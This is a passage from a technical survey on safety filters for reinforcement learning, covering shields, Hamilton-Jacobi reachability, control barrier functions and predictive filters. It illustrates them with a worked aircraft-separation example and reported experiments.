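A shield can intervene before or after the policy chooses an action. A pre-shield gives the policy a list of allowed actions to choose from, so the policy must be able to accept such a list. Popular deep RL algorithms, including PPO, have versions that can. A post-shield checks the action that the policy proposes and replaces it if necessary. It works with any policy, even one that can't be retrained, but the designer must decide which action to substitute. Alshiekh and colleagues suggest that the policy submit a ranked list of actions, from which the shield executes the first allowed one.

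### The encounter on a grid

In the encounter between two aircraft, the leader holds its speed and the follower must stay 5 NM behind. A simple discrete model has one-minute steps, closing speeds of 0, 20, 40 and 60 knots, and gaps in steps of a third of a nautical mile. Each minute, the follower either holds its speed or slows by 20 knots. Once the closing speed is zero, it holds. The model conservatively calculates the distance lost each minute from the closing speed at the start of that minute. A minute that begins at 60 knots therefore reduces the gap by 1 NM, even if the follower slows. The reduction is 0.67 NM at 40 knots and 0.33 NM at 20 knots.

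The failure states are those with a gap below 5 NM. The table shows the smallest gap still outside the dangerous set after each round of the recursion, the resulting rule for holding speed, and the exact limit from the formula 5 + c²/2400.

| Closing speed (knots) | Round 1 (NM) | Round 2 (NM) | Round 3 (NM) | "Hold" allowed from (NM) | Exact limit of safe set (NM) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.00 | 5.00 | 5.00 | 5.00 | 5.00 |
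| 20 | 5.33 | 5.33 | 5.33 | 5.67 | 5.17 |
| 40 | 5.67 | 6.00 | 6.00 | 6.67 | 5.67 |
| 60 | 6.00 | 6.67 | 7.00 | 8.00 | 6.50 |

At 60 knots, the first round removes every gap below 6 NM, because either action reduces the gap by 1 NM. The second round also removes 6.33 NM, because braking from there leads to 5.33 NM at 40 knots, which the first round removed. The third round removes 6.67 NM for a similar reason, and a fourth changes nothing. The safe set at 60 knots therefore begins at 7 NM, from which braking reduces the gap to 6, then 5.33 and finally 5 NM. The shield allows "hold" only at gaps of 8 NM or more, since holding for a minute reduces the gap by 1 NM and leaves the closing speed unchanged.

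The exact limit at 60 knots is 6.5 NM, half a nautical mile less than the discrete model's limit. The difference arises because the model uses a closing speed 10 knots above the true average for each minute of braking, which adds 0.5 NM over three minutes. Half-minute steps with speeds 10 knots apart would lower the model's limit to 6.75 NM but need about seven times as many states.

A coarser grid would waste more airspace. If the model stored gaps in whole nautical miles and rounded every prediction down, the safe set at 60 knots would begin at 8 NM. Rounding to the nearest mile instead would make the shield unsafe. From 5 NM at 20 knots, the predicted gap of 4.67 NM would become 5 NM, and the program would not detect the failure.

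So far the opponent has had no moves. If the leader can slow by 20 knots once during the encounter, the model needs another feature to record whether it has done so. Until it has, the safe set at 60 knots begins at 8 NM instead of 7, because the leader could cancel the effect of the follower's first minute of braking by slowing during that minute.

### Shields that tolerate a small risk

An absolute shield is of little use if a rare event can make every action unsafe. Suppose that each minute the pilot has an independent 1 per cent chance of missing an instruction to slow. An absolute shield has to allow for the pilot missing every instruction, so no gap would count as safe while the follower is closing in.

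A probabilistic shield uses the probabilities instead. Let r_h(s) be the lowest achievable probability of failure within h steps from state s. It is 1 if s is a failure state. For all other states, r₀(s) = 0, and

r_h(s, a) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) · r_{h−1}(s′), summed over the next states s′

r_h(s) = the minimum of r_h(s, a) over all actions a

The shield allows action a if r_h(s, a) is at most a threshold ε. The next table applies this rule to the encounter at a closing speed of 60 knots, with a horizon of ten minutes and a threshold of 0.1 per cent.

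| Gap (NM) | Risk if the controller orders "slow" | Risk if it orders "hold" | Actions within the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 2.97% | 100% | none |
| 8 | 0.04% | 2.97% | slow |
| 9 | 0.0004% | 0.04% | slow, hold |

At 7 NM, the pilot has to follow three instructions in a row, so the risk is 1 − 0.99³, or 2.97 per cent. Neither action meets the threshold, so the shield needs a fallback rule. The rule in *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues, 2026) allows the safest action and any others whose risk is within a small margin of the lowest.

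Jansen and colleagues used a relative threshold in their original probabilistic shield. It allows an action if δ times its risk is no more than the risk of the safest action, so with δ = 0.5 an action may be up to twice as risky as the safest one. This always leaves at least one action available, but it can be needlessly strict. At 9 NM, it would block "hold" because it is about 100 times riskier than "slow", although the risk of "hold" is only 0.04 per cent. If the safest action has zero risk, a relative threshold blocks every action with a nonzero risk.

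*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* demonstrates the benefit of a small tolerance with a simulated delivery drone flying among buildings. Wind pushed the drone off course with a probability of 5 per cent per step, and the shield looked 20 steps ahead. With ε = 0, the drone learned to fly all the way round a building. With ε at 3 or 5 per cent, it took a shorter route between the buildings and earned a higher reward, while keeping slightly further from the walls than a drone without a shield. Safety violations became rarer as ε fell.

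### Why a threshold at each step does not limit the total risk

If the threshold is 1 in 10,000 and a policy takes an action with exactly that risk 1,000 times, the probability of at least one failure is 1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 10 per cent. The shield allows the action every time, because each calculation starts from the present state and assumes that the controller will act as safely as possible afterwards. The calculation leaves out the risks that the policy has already taken, and Brorholt and colleagues say this is to save computing time.

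Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026) found that the problem occurs in practice in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*. They tested a controller that had to serve requests before its battery ran out. Without a shield, it failed 47.9 per cent of the time, far above the limit of 1 per cent. A shield that judged each action by how much more risk it carried than the safest action never intervened, so the failure rate did not change.

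*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* nevertheless favours judging each step separately, partly because a shield that counts earlier risks may block an action over dangers the system has already escaped. An aircraft that has survived a risk is indeed in no more danger than one that never took it. But a safety target for a whole flight limits how often the policy fails across many flights, including those that did not survive the earlier risks, so the shield has to count those risks to enforce the target.

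*Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall, 2025) adds a remaining risk budget q to the state. The budget starts at p, the total risk permitted. With each action, the policy also chooses a budget for each possible next state. The average of these budgets, weighted by the probabilities of the next states, must not exceed the current budget. Each state's budget must also be at least the lowest risk achievable from that state, so a failure state must receive a budget of 1. Since the average budget never rises above p, the probability of failure cannot exceed p.

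For example, suppose the total budget is 1 per cent and an action causes immediate failure with a probability of 0.4 per cent. If the system survives, its new budget q′ must satisfy

0.004 × 1 + 0.996 × q′ ≤ 0.01

so q′ is at most 0.602 per cent. The policy can afford the action once more, which leaves 0.203 per cent, and the shield then blocks a third attempt. The total risk is 0.8 per cent. A shield that applied a 1 per cent threshold at every step could allow the action indefinitely.

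Heck and colleagues proved that a shield that observes only the policy's actual choices cannot in general be both safe and fully permissive when the safety rule tolerates some risk. Suppose the system moves at random to one of two states with equal probability, each state offers a safe action and one that always causes failure, and the permitted total risk is 50 per cent. A policy that takes the fatal action in only one state is within the limit, but a policy that takes it in both always fails. If the system reaches the first state and the policy proposes the fatal action, the shield cannot distinguish between these policies, so it must either block some acceptable policies or allow some unacceptable ones. The budget method avoids this problem by requiring the policy to declare in advance how it divides its risk budget between the two states.

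Heck and colleagues also built shields that track the history of choices and gradually allow more combinations of risky actions, as long as the total risk stays within the limit. In a drone delivery task with a limit of 20 per cent, an absolute shield allowed 21 per cent of the actions that one policy proposed. A history-tracking shield allowed 66 per cent and kept the failure rate at exactly 20 per cent. When the drone acted at random in the same task, the history-tracking shield allowed no more actions than the absolute one.

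All these calculations need transition probabilities, which engineers often have to estimate from data. Brorholt and colleagues assume only that they know which transitions are possible, and update the shield as the data accumulate. If the estimated risk of an action is between 10 and 30 per cent and the limit is 20 per cent, a cautious shield blocks the action and an optimistic one allows it. Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, combine the risk budget with the worst transition probabilities consistent with the data, so the limit on total risk holds with a stated statistical confidence. *ProSh* (2025) needs no given model because it learns to estimate the risk, but its guarantee depends on how accurate that estimate is.

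### Model size and measured effects

*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* reports that current methods can handle billions of states, but that real applications may need far more. Alshiekh and colleagues took at most two seconds to compute each of their small shields, which covered grid worlds, a simulated car and the water tank. The car never crashed with a shield, but was still crashing at the end of training without one. Looking up actions is also fast. In tests of history-tracking shields on models with up to 87,000 states, the slowest shield handled about 700 decisions per second on one processor core.

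To handle the 10¹² states in Pac-Man, Jansen and colleagues examined only what could happen in the next ten steps from each situation, which left models of around a million states. They also ignored distant ghosts, calculated the risk from each remaining ghost separately and combined the results. The table shows how often the player won during 300 training games.

| Maze size and number of ghosts | Computing time | Games won without shield | Games won with shield |
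|---|---|---|---|
| 9 × 7, one ghost | 10 minutes | 4% | 84% |
| 17 × 6, two ghosts | 18 minutes | 4% | 40% |
| 17 × 10, three ghosts | 1 hour | 1% | 7% |
| 27 × 25, four ghosts | 5.5 hours | 0% | 0% |

The shield helped a lot against one or two ghosts, but the player still could not win games against four. Jansen and colleagues explain that looking ten steps ahead is not enough to prevent three or four ghosts from surrounding the player. The average score in the largest maze still rose from −129 to 340 because the shield often saved the player for a while.

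Treating the ghosts separately may also hide some of the danger. The same problem could arise in air traffic if one small table were used for every pair of aircraft on a route, a tempting shortcut because a joint model of ten aircraft is far too large. If three aircraft fly in a line, the table for the front pair may require the middle aircraft to slow down, while the table for the rear pair requires it to keep its speed. The three aircraft together may then have no safe action, even though each pair has one.

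A shield can cover only some states. Jansen and colleagues also tested shields on forklift trucks in a simulated warehouse, where most of the danger was near the exit. When they shielded only the eight crossings closest to the exit, the share of successful runs rose from 16 to 71 per cent, and shielding more crossings added little. Engineers can also verify a network first and place a shield only where verification fails. In many of these experiments, shields also sped up learning.

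### Explaining a shield's decisions

A shield's table does not include the reasons for its entries, so an air traffic controller cannot tell why their automated assistant blocks an aircraft from holding its speed.

*Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Rieder, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) turns the table into a set of small decision trees, each a series of yes-or-no questions about the state. The first tree sorts states into four categories. A state is safe if every action meets the risk threshold, critical if only some do, dangerous if none does, and unsafe if the failure has already happened. In the probabilistic example above, a gap of 9 NM is safe, 8 NM is critical, 7 NM is dangerous, and anything below 5 NM is unsafe. A second tree shows which actions the shield allows in the current kind of situation.

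If the user asks why the shield blocks an action, the program lists the most likely sequences of events that lead from that action to a failure, until their combined probability exceeds the threshold. For "hold" at 8 NM, the list could include a sequence in which the gap shrinks to 7 NM in a minute and a single missed instruction then causes a loss of separation.

For a car on a three-lane motorway, the original table had 232,216 entries. A single tree for the whole shield needed 555 nodes. With the new method, the first tree had 57 nodes and the trees for particular situations averaged about 45. For an aircraft that had to stay within 0.8 metres of a taxiway's centreline, the method reduced a table of 1,105 entries to a tree with 21 nodes and further trees averaging 6.

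Rieder and colleagues measured the size of the trees but have not yet tested whether people understand them. The trees are small partly because engineers supplied useful features, such as the distance to the nearest vehicle. Air traffic controllers already think in terms of similar quantities, so suitable features should be easy to find. But the trees explain only why the shield blocked an action, not why the network proposed it. They also rely on the allowed actions depending only on the current state. If the shield tracks a risk budget, it may allow an action at 8 NM one time and block it the next, so the explanation would have to include the risks taken earlier.

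## Reachable sets and barrier functions for continuous motion

The shield for the encounter between two aircraft required a gap of 7 NM at a closing speed of 60 knots, 0.5 NM more than necessary, because its model calculated the aircraft's motion in one-minute steps. Control engineers usually avoid such steps by describing motion with differential equations, which give the rate of change of every quantity at each instant. Actions can then take any value in a range, such as a deceleration of 7.3 knots per minute.

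Two kinds of safeguard use these equations. Hamilton-Jacobi reachability computes the largest safe set numerically, but the computation required grows steeply with the number of state variables. A barrier function describes a safe set, often a smaller one, with a formula. It needs little computation at run time, but someone has to find the formula first.

### The worst future distance

A shield's table records only whether each state is safe, while Hamilton-Jacobi reachability computes a number for each state that also measures the remaining safety margin. The calculation starts from the signed distance to failure, ℓ(x), which is positive outside the failure set and negative inside it. In the encounter, ℓ is the gap minus 5 NM, so it is 2.5 NM at a gap of 7.5 NM and −0.2 NM at a gap of 4.8 NM.

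The signed distance describes only the present. The value function V(x) is the smallest signed distance that will occur from now on if the controller acts as well as possible and the disturbance is as bad as the model allows. In the encounter, the best action is full braking, which uses up v²/2400 NM from a closing speed of v knots. If the leader holds its speed, then

V = gap − 5 − v²/2400.

At a gap of 7.5 NM and a closing speed of 60 knots, V is 1, so the follower can keep the gap at or above 6 NM. At a gap of 6 NM, V is −0.5 and loss of separation is unavoidable. The safe set consists of the states where V is not negative.

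Hsu and colleagues trace the idea of replacing a yes-or-no question with a score back to Rufus Isaacs, who studied pursuit and evasion at the RAND Corporation in the 1950s. A pursuit game is a "game of kind" when all that matters is whether the pursuer catches the evader. It becomes a "game of degree" when the two compete over how close they will get, and the best strategies for this second game are also best for the first.

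In discrete time, a program computes V backwards from the end of a chosen horizon of H steps, where V_H = ℓ:

V_k(x) = min{ ℓ(x), max_u min_d V_{k+1}(f(x, u, d)) }

The worst distance from now on is either the present one or the worst that follows from the next state, whichever is smaller. As the time steps shrink to zero, the recursion becomes a partial differential equation. Mitchell, Bayen and Tomlin (2005), in *A Time-Dependent Hamilton–Jacobi Formulation of Reachable Sets for Continuous Dynamic Games*, proved a version that suits numerical methods:

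∂V/∂t + min{0, H(x, ∇V)} = 0, with V = ℓ at t = 0

H(x, p) = max_u min_d p · f(x, u, d)

Here f is the rate of change of the state, ∇V contains the slope of V in each direction, and the program works backwards from t = 0. H now denotes a function, the Hamiltonian, which gives the fastest rate at which the controller can raise V against the worst disturbance. Where H is negative, V falls even under the best control. Taking the minimum with zero stops V from recovering later. Without it, two aircraft that lost separation and then flew apart again before the end of the horizon would count as safe.

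The formula for the encounter satisfies this equation. At 60 knots, the shrinking gap lowers V by 1 NM per minute, while full braking reduces v²/2400 and so raises V at the same rate. H is therefore zero, and V no longer changes as the horizon grows.

The states with negative V form the backward reachable tube, from which the disturbance can force a failure within the horizon. The guarantee therefore covers only that horizon. With a horizon of two minutes, the program would accept a gap of 6.4 NM at 60 knots, because two minutes of full braking use up only 1.33 NM, but the aircraft would lose separation in the third minute. For a permanent guarantee, the program has to continue until V stops changing.

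The theorem linking the sign of V to safety also needs a condition that the 2005 paper left out. *An Update to the Level Set Theorems in Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (Hirsch, McEneaney and colleagues, 2026) showed that for each state and action, the motions the disturbance can cause must form a convex set, so that any mixture of two possible motions is also possible. In its counterexample, the disturbance can push only fully left or fully right, and the theorem wrongly classifies a state as doomed. A leader that can choose any deceleration between 0 and 10 knots per minute satisfies the condition. Hirsch and colleagues do not think the omission should immediately concern practitioners.

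### The filter that follows from the value function

Once V is known, the filter checks at each step whether the policy's action leads to a state with V ≥ 0 for every possible disturbance. If so, it allows the action. Otherwise, it substitutes the action that maximizes the worst-case value of V. Hsu and colleagues call this filter least restrictive because it overrides only actions that could take the system out of the largest safe set.

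From any state with V ≥ 0, the filtered system never fails, whatever action the policy proposes, as long as the disturbance stays within its assumed bounds, the sensors measure the state accurately, the filter checks often enough, and the computed V is correct.

The filter's interventions can be abrupt. Suppose the model allows the leader to slow by up to 10 knots per minute. In the worst case, braking then reduces the closing speed half as fast, and V becomes gap − 5 − v²/1200. If the policy keeps commanding constant speed, the filter commands full braking when V reaches zero. But if the leader is not slowing, V immediately rises, the filter returns control to the policy, and V falls to zero again. The crew would receive rapidly alternating "slow" and "hold" commands, a pattern Hsu and colleagues call control chatter.

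### Two aircraft that can turn

Mitchell and colleagues tested their method on a harder encounter, in which two aircraft fly at the same level and can turn but not change speed. One is the evader, whose turn rate u the controller chooses. The other is the pursuer, whose turn rate d is the disturbance, so the calculation assumes that it will turn in whatever way brings the two aircraft together. Only their relative position and heading matter, which reduces the state to three variables. Measured from the evader, x is the distance ahead, y the distance to the left and ψ the difference in heading. If the evader flies at speed s₁ and the pursuer at s₂, then

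dx/dt = −s₁ + s₂ cos ψ + u y

dy/dt = s₂ sin ψ − u x

dψ/dt = d − u

The terms with u y and u x appear because the frame of reference turns with the evader. The failure set contains every state in which the distance between the aircraft is below the minimum, whatever their headings, so it is a cylinder in a three-dimensional plot of x, y and ψ. The reachable set extends many miles ahead of the evader but hardly behind it, because the evader always moves forward.

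Mathematicians had already solved this game by hand for two identical vehicles, so Mitchell and colleagues could check the program against the exact answer. Over about 240,000 points on the surface of the set, the average error was less than 3 per cent of the width of a grid cell, and the largest was about one cell width. The errors can have either sign, and the method aims for the most accurate surface rather than one that is certain to enclose all the dangerous states, so a filter needs a small margin to cover them.

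They also applied the method to recorded traffic from the Oakland control centre, which covers northern California and Nevada. For each pair of aircraft, the program looked up a precomputed set for the right speeds and turn rates and checked whether either aircraft was inside the other's set. In about 1,600 cases, it caught every potential conflict and raised three false alarms. In one detected conflict, a flight from Philadelphia to San Francisco was on course to meet one from Anchorage to Los Angeles, and the controller told the first to descend.

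Three false alarms are very few for a method that assumes hostile pilots, perhaps because an airliner at cruising speed turns so slowly that even a hostile pilot cannot reach much of the sky. The program missed no conflicts in 1,600 cases, but by the rule of three, this shows only that it probably misses a conflict in fewer than 1 case in 500. The experiment also tested only detection and did not use the computed turns to steer an aircraft.

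### The cost of each further variable

A program that solves the equation stores V on a grid. With 100 points per variable, the grid for two aircraft has 100³ cells, or one million. Each further aircraft adds three variables, so three aircraft need 100⁶ cells, or one trillion, and ten aircraft need 10⁵⁴. At four bytes per cell, V takes up 4 megabytes for two aircraft and 4 terabytes for three.

Faster computers have made small problems much faster to solve. In 2005, Mitchell and colleagues found that problems with four or five variables were slow but feasible to solve. In *Online Hamilton–Jacobi Reachability Onboard the Robot Control Loop*, Weekly and Bayen (2026) solved the two-aircraft problem in 9 milliseconds on one workstation graphics processor, and a four-variable pursuit problem with about a million cells in 16 milliseconds. Earlier users typically spent minutes or hours on each problem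 and used the result for a whole mission. At the new speeds, a vehicle can recompute its safe set whenever the wind or an obstacle changes.

But the exponential growth remains. At the same rate per cell, a trillion cells would take about five hours, not counting the extra time steps a finer grid needs. Hsu and colleagues put the practical limit for general systems at six continuous state variables.

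Some larger systems can be analysed by splitting them into smaller subsystems. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (Bansal, Chen and colleagues, 2017) describes exact calculations made this way for a drone model with ten variables. If a system cannot be split exactly, an engineer can treat some variables as disturbances, which keeps the result safe but enlarges the forbidden region. For traffic, planners can rank the vehicles and have each one treat those ranked above it as moving obstacles. The paper also reports a proof of collision avoidance for three vehicles, which had previously been infeasible. The proof combines reachable sets for each pair of vehicles with an optimisation program that decides which vehicle avoids which.

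Neural networks are a more general way to avoid the grid. DeepReach trains a network to approximate V by inserting the network's output into the Hamilton-Jacobi equation at sampled states and adjusting the weights to reduce the mismatch. A network with a million weights takes up 4 megabytes regardless of the number of variables, and a filter can evaluate it quickly.

Weekly and Bayen describe a neural value function as harder to certify than a grid solution, and Hsu and colleagues warn that filters built on learned value functions have no guarantee by default. Suppose the aircraft are 6.3 NM apart and closing at 60 knots. The true value is −0.2, but a network that is wrong by 0.3 outputs 0.1, and the filter raises no alarm. A margin of 0.3 NM would cover this error, but the engineer could rely on it only if they knew that the network is never wrong by more than that. Testing the network at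 3,000 random states without finding a larger error shows only that such errors probably affect fewer than 1 state in 1,000. An aggressive policy may spend much of its time near the boundary of the safe set, where these errors matter most.

### Limiting how fast the margin shrinks

A barrier function h(x) is non-negative on a safe set and negative outside it. Instead of waiting until h reaches zero, a filter can limit how fast it falls:

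dh/dt ≥ −αh

The positive number α is the decay rate. If h falls as fast as the condition permits, it follows h(0)e^(−αt), which approaches zero without crossing it. With a decay rate of 0.5 per minute, h can lose at most 39 per cent of its value in a minute. At h = 0, it cannot fall.

For many vehicles, the action enters the equations of motion linearly, so that the rate of change of the state is f(x) + g(x)u. The condition then becomes

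∇h(x) · (f(x) + g(x)u) ≥ −αh(x)

For h to be a barrier function, every state in the safe set must have at least one available action that satisfies this inequality. A system that starts in the set then stays there forever, provided that the controller always satisfies the inequality and its output does not change too abruptly with the state (Mestres, Mousavi and colleagues, *Explicit Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters and their Resource-Aware Computation*, 2025). As with reachability, this guarantee is absolute only for the model. The basic version does not include disturbances, but other versions do.

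Many actions may satisfy the inequality, and the filter chooses the one closest to the policy's action π(x):

minimise ‖u − π(x)‖² over all available actions u

subject to ∇h(x) · (f(x) + g(x)u) ≥ −αh(x)

This is a quadratic program, an optimisation problem with a squared objective and linear constraints, and computers solve it quickly and reliably. If the policy's own action satisfies the constraint, the filter leaves it unchanged.

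For the encounter, a suitable barrier function is

h = gap − 5 − v²/(2a)

where v is the closing speed and a the greatest deceleration. It is convenient to measure v in NM per minute, so that 60 knots is 1 and a deceleration of 20 knots per minute is 1/3. If the follower decelerates at a rate u, the gap shrinks at the rate v and the closing speed falls at the rate u, which gives

dh/dt = −v + vu/a = −v(1 − u/a)

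Substituting this into the barrier condition and solving for u gives the least deceleration the filter accepts:

u ≥ a(1 − αh/v)

At a gap of 7.5 NM and a closing speed of 60 knots, h is 1. With a decay rate of 0.5 per minute, αh/v is 0.5, so the follower must use at least half its greatest deceleration. If the policy's command is to hold speed, the filter replaces it with a deceleration of 10 knots per minute. At the same closing speed but a gap of 8.5 NM, h is 2 and the follower may hold speed. At 6.5 NM, h is zero and the follower must use its greatest deceleration.

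The table shows a policy that always proposes holding speed, starting from a gap of 7.5 NM. The reachability filter allows this for one minute and then commands full braking, while the barrier filter intervenes immediately but more gently.

| Minute | Reachability filter: closing speed (knots) | Reachability filter: gap (NM) | Barrier filter: deceleration (knots per minute) | Barrier filter: closing speed (knots) | Barrier filter: gap (NM) |
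|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 7.50 | 10.0 | 60 | 7.50 |
| 1 | 60 | 6.50 | 12.5 | 49 | 6.59 |
| 2 | 40 | 5.67 | 13.8 | 35 | 5.89 |
| 3 | 20 | 5.17 | 13.8 | 21 | 5.42 |
| 4 | 0 | 5.00 | 10.7 | 9 | 5.17 |

The barrier filter never commands a deceleration above 14 knots per minute, so it keeps some braking in reserve in case the leader slows unexpectedly, but it restricts the policy earlier. Raising the decay rate would make the filter intervene later and brake harder, until it behaved almost like the reachability filter.

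A high decay rate is also risky if the filter acts only at intervals. Suppose α is 2 per minute, the gap is 7 NM and the closing speed is 60 knots. Then h is 0.5 and αh/v is 1, so the follower may hold its speed at that instant. But if the next check comes a minute later, the gap will have shrunk to 6 NM and h will be −0.5. Mestres and colleagues confirm that safety can lapse between updates and point to stricter versions of the constraint that prevent this. In the encounter, the filter is safe as long as α times the interval is at most 1. With α at 0.5 per minute, it could check as rarely as every two minutes.

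When the controller has several inputs to adjust, the quadratic program divides the correction between them. Suppose the automated controller can also tell the leader to speed up, and the closing speed must fall by at least 10 knots per minute. The filter would slow the follower by 5 knots per minute and speed up the leader by the same amount, because this correction has the smallest sum of squares.

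Lin and Xu (2026) point out in *Curvature-Guided Safety Filters* that choosing the smallest change ignores long-term performance. They instead weight each part of the action by how sharply the expected future reward drops when that part changes. If the leader's speed had four times the weight of the follower's, the filter would slow the follower by 8 knots per minute and speed up the leader by only 2. The constraint is unchanged, so the safety guarantee still holds. In simulations of a drone that had to follow a path and avoid obstacles, the weighted filter lost less performance than the usual one.

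### Finding a barrier function

In the encounter, h is the value function V in different units. More generally, Hsu and colleagues explain that V is a valid barrier function for the largest safe set whenever it is continuously differentiable, meaning that its slopes never jump. An engineer can therefore compute V on a grid and use it in a quadratic program to avoid chatter. But V often has kinks. For example, when two aircraft meet head-on, turning left may be as good as turning right, and the slope of V can jump between the two cases.

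For systems too large for a grid, the engineer has to find h another way. The obvious candidate for the encounter, h = gap − 5, fails because its rate of change is −v, which does not depend on the deceleration. No action available to the filter can therefore change how fast the margin is shrinking at that instant.

High-order barrier functions solve this by adding a second condition. The engineer first requires the closing speed v to be at most α(gap − 5), so that the follower approaches more slowly as the gap narrows. The filter then uses the margin, α(gap − 5) − v, as a new barrier function, whose rate of change does depend on the deceleration.

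This recipe doesn't require knowing braking distances, but it also doesn't account for how quickly the follower can slow down. When the new margin is zero, the follower has to decelerate by at least αv. With α at 0.5 per minute and a closing speed of 60 knots, that is 30 knots per minute. The follower can manage only 20, so the quadratic program would have no solution. Lowering α to 1/3 per minute reduces the required deceleration to 20 knots per minute, but the follower must then stay at least 8 NM behind at 60 knots instead of 6.5.

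Barrier functions are hard to find mainly because actuators have limits. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026) note in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* that systematic methods exist when the controls are unlimited, but that finding a suitable safe set becomes difficult once they are bounded. If the equations of motion are polynomials, a program can search for a polynomial h and prove that it meets the required conditions by rewriting certain expressions as sums of squares, which are never negative. Other researchers learn h from examples of safe behaviour, and some train a neural network as h and then prove that it satisfies the condition. Hsu and colleagues find that existing methods tend to work only for restricted classes of systems and scale poorly to complex robots.

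Singletary and colleagues built their safety filter from a fallback manoeuvre and tested it on a modified F-16 fighter in September 2024. The filter used a model with eight state variables, too many for an ordinary grid. It blended the pilot's commands with the fallback manoeuvre rather than solving a quadratic program. A human pilot tried to break limits on altitude, position and acceleration, and the filter completed all 14 test points. For example, the aircraft stayed between a floor of 18,700 feet and a ceiling of 22,700 feet throughout.

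In the model used for the acceleration test, restricting the pilot's command to between 0.2 and 4 g (multiples of normal gravity) guarantees that the actual acceleration stays in that range. The real aircraft overshot the limits by fractions of a g, which Singletary and colleagues attribute to the delay between command and response. The tests are good evidence that a barrier-based filter can work on a fast aircraft, but 14 test points are too few to reveal much about rare failures, and none involved a learned policy.

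### Constraints that conflict

With several barrier functions, the quadratic program includes one constraint for each. Ten aircraft form 45 pairs, and a program with 45 linear constraints is far easier to solve than an equation on a grid of 10⁵⁴ cells. This is the main practical advantage of barrier functions for traffic. But, like separate shields for each pair of aircraft, the constraints can conflict and leave no action that satisfies them all.

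Suppose three aircraft fly in a line and the leader holds its speed. The middle aircraft is 7 NM behind the leader, and the last is 7.5 NM behind the middle one. Each follower is closing on the aircraft ahead of it at 60 knots and can slow by up to 20 knots per minute, and α is 0.5 per minute.

For the front pair, h is 0.5, so the middle aircraft must slow by at least 15 knots per minute. For the rear pair, h is 1, so the last aircraft must slow by at least 10 knots per minute more than the middle one. The last aircraft would therefore have to slow by at least 25 knots per minute, which it cannot do. The barrier function for the rear pair rests on the assumption that the aircraft ahead will hold its speed, but the constraint for the front pair requires that aircraft to brake.

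In this case, a better program could not have found a way out. The last aircraft is 14.5 NM behind the leader and closing on it at 120 knots. Full braking uses up 6 NM and leaves it 8.5 NM behind, but the middle aircraft needs 5 NM on either side, or 10 NM in total. Loss of separation was already unavoidable, although both pairwise barrier functions were positive. A third one for the outer pair,

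h = distance − 10 − v²/(2a)

would be −1.5 here, and would have made the filter act earlier. But somebody has to realise that the constraint is missing, and longer lines and crossing routes may need others. The guarantee for several barrier functions therefore has a further condition, that some action satisfies all the constraints at every state the system can reach.

Engineers sometimes merge the barrier functions into one, but Mestres and colleagues warn that this may shrink the safe set and still does not ensure that a solution exists. Another common remedy is to add slack variables, which let the program violate a constraint for a large penalty. The program then always returns an action, but safety is not guaranteed whenever the slack is nonzero. Mestres and colleagues used slack variables in a simulation of a mid-size aircraft, which stayed within its roll and yaw rate limits even though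 the proof no longer guaranteed that it would.

The software that solves the quadratic program is also a concern in aviation, because regulators would have to certify it for every flight condition and it may not finish in time. Mestres and colleagues avoid it with an explicit formula that gives the best action once the active constraints, those the solution only just satisfies, are identified. These rarely change from one moment to the next, so the filter tries the previous set first. In the aircraft simulation, it had to search for a new set at only 8 of 3,000 updates.

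### Places where the filtered system gets stuck

A barrier function keeps the system safe but does not ensure that it makes progress. Under the barrier filter in the encounter, the follower keeps slowing after the last row of the table and settles just over 5 NM behind the leader, at almost the same speed. If the policy always outputs a command to hold speed, the aircraft will follow the slower one indefinitely, even if a free lane lies 3.5 NM to the side. The filter does not trigger a lane change, because staying behind is safe.

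Control engineers call such a state an undesired equilibrium. Suppose a drone that can move in any direction has to reach a point on the far side of a long, straight wall, and its policy always steers directly towards that point. As the drone nears the wall, the filter removes the part of the motion that points into the wall. The drone slides along the wall until it is directly opposite its goal. There, the policy's motion points straight into the wall, so the filter removes all of it and the drone stops. If a gust pushes the drone sideways, the policy steers it back to the same place.

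Whether a drone stays stuck depends on the obstacle's shape. In front of a round tower, it can also stop at the point directly opposite its goal, but a slight push to either side sends it around the tower. A wall or, worse, a U-shaped courtyard traps it permanently.

Adding another constraint that requires progress does not solve the problem. *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (Kushwaha and Biron, 2025) describes control Lyapunov functions, which are zero at the goal and positive elsewhere, and which the controller must keep reducing. Distance to the goal is a natural choice. But at the wall, no permitted motion brings the drone closer, so the two constraints conflict, and Lin and Xu note that a filter combining them can have no solution. The drone must first move away from its goal to get round the wall. A filter that checks only the present instant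 cannot plan this detour, so the policy or a separate planner must.

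## Look-ahead filters and switching to a fallback controller

Shields, reachable sets and barrier functions all require someone to work out a safe set before the system operates. A look-ahead filter needs much less preparation. At each step, it simulates the policy's proposed action from the current state and checks whether the system could still get to safety afterwards. It examines only situations that arise, so it can handle systems with too many variables for a grid, but it must compute all this while the system is running.

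Many controllers, including the rules-based air traffic agent of Kent and colleagues, simulate their options before acting, but a simulation that ends without a failure does not prove an action safe. In the two-aircraft encounter, for example, a follower that is 7.2 NM behind the leader and closing at 60 knots can hold its speed for two minutes and still be legally separated, but by then it cannot slow down in time to stay separated.

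The simulation therefore has to end in a terminal set, which contains states from which a known controller can keep the system safe forever. In the encounter, these can be the states in which the follower is at least 5 NM behind the leader and no faster. The aircraft must be able to reach these states but doesn't have to stay in them. For a ground robot, the terminal set may be the states in which it is standing still away from obstacles.

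### The predictive safety filter

Model predictive control (MPC) uses a dynamics model to find the best sequence of actions over a limited horizon, applies only the first action, and repeats the calculation at the next step. Wabersich and Zeilinger (2018), in *Safe exploration of nonlinear dynamical systems*, turned this method into a safety filter for RL. If the policy proposes π(x) in state x, the filter solves

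minimise ‖u₀ − π(x)‖ over all sequences of available actions u₀, …, u_{N−1}

subject to x₀ = x and x_{i+1} = f(x_i, u_i), with no x_i in the failure set and x_N in the terminal set.

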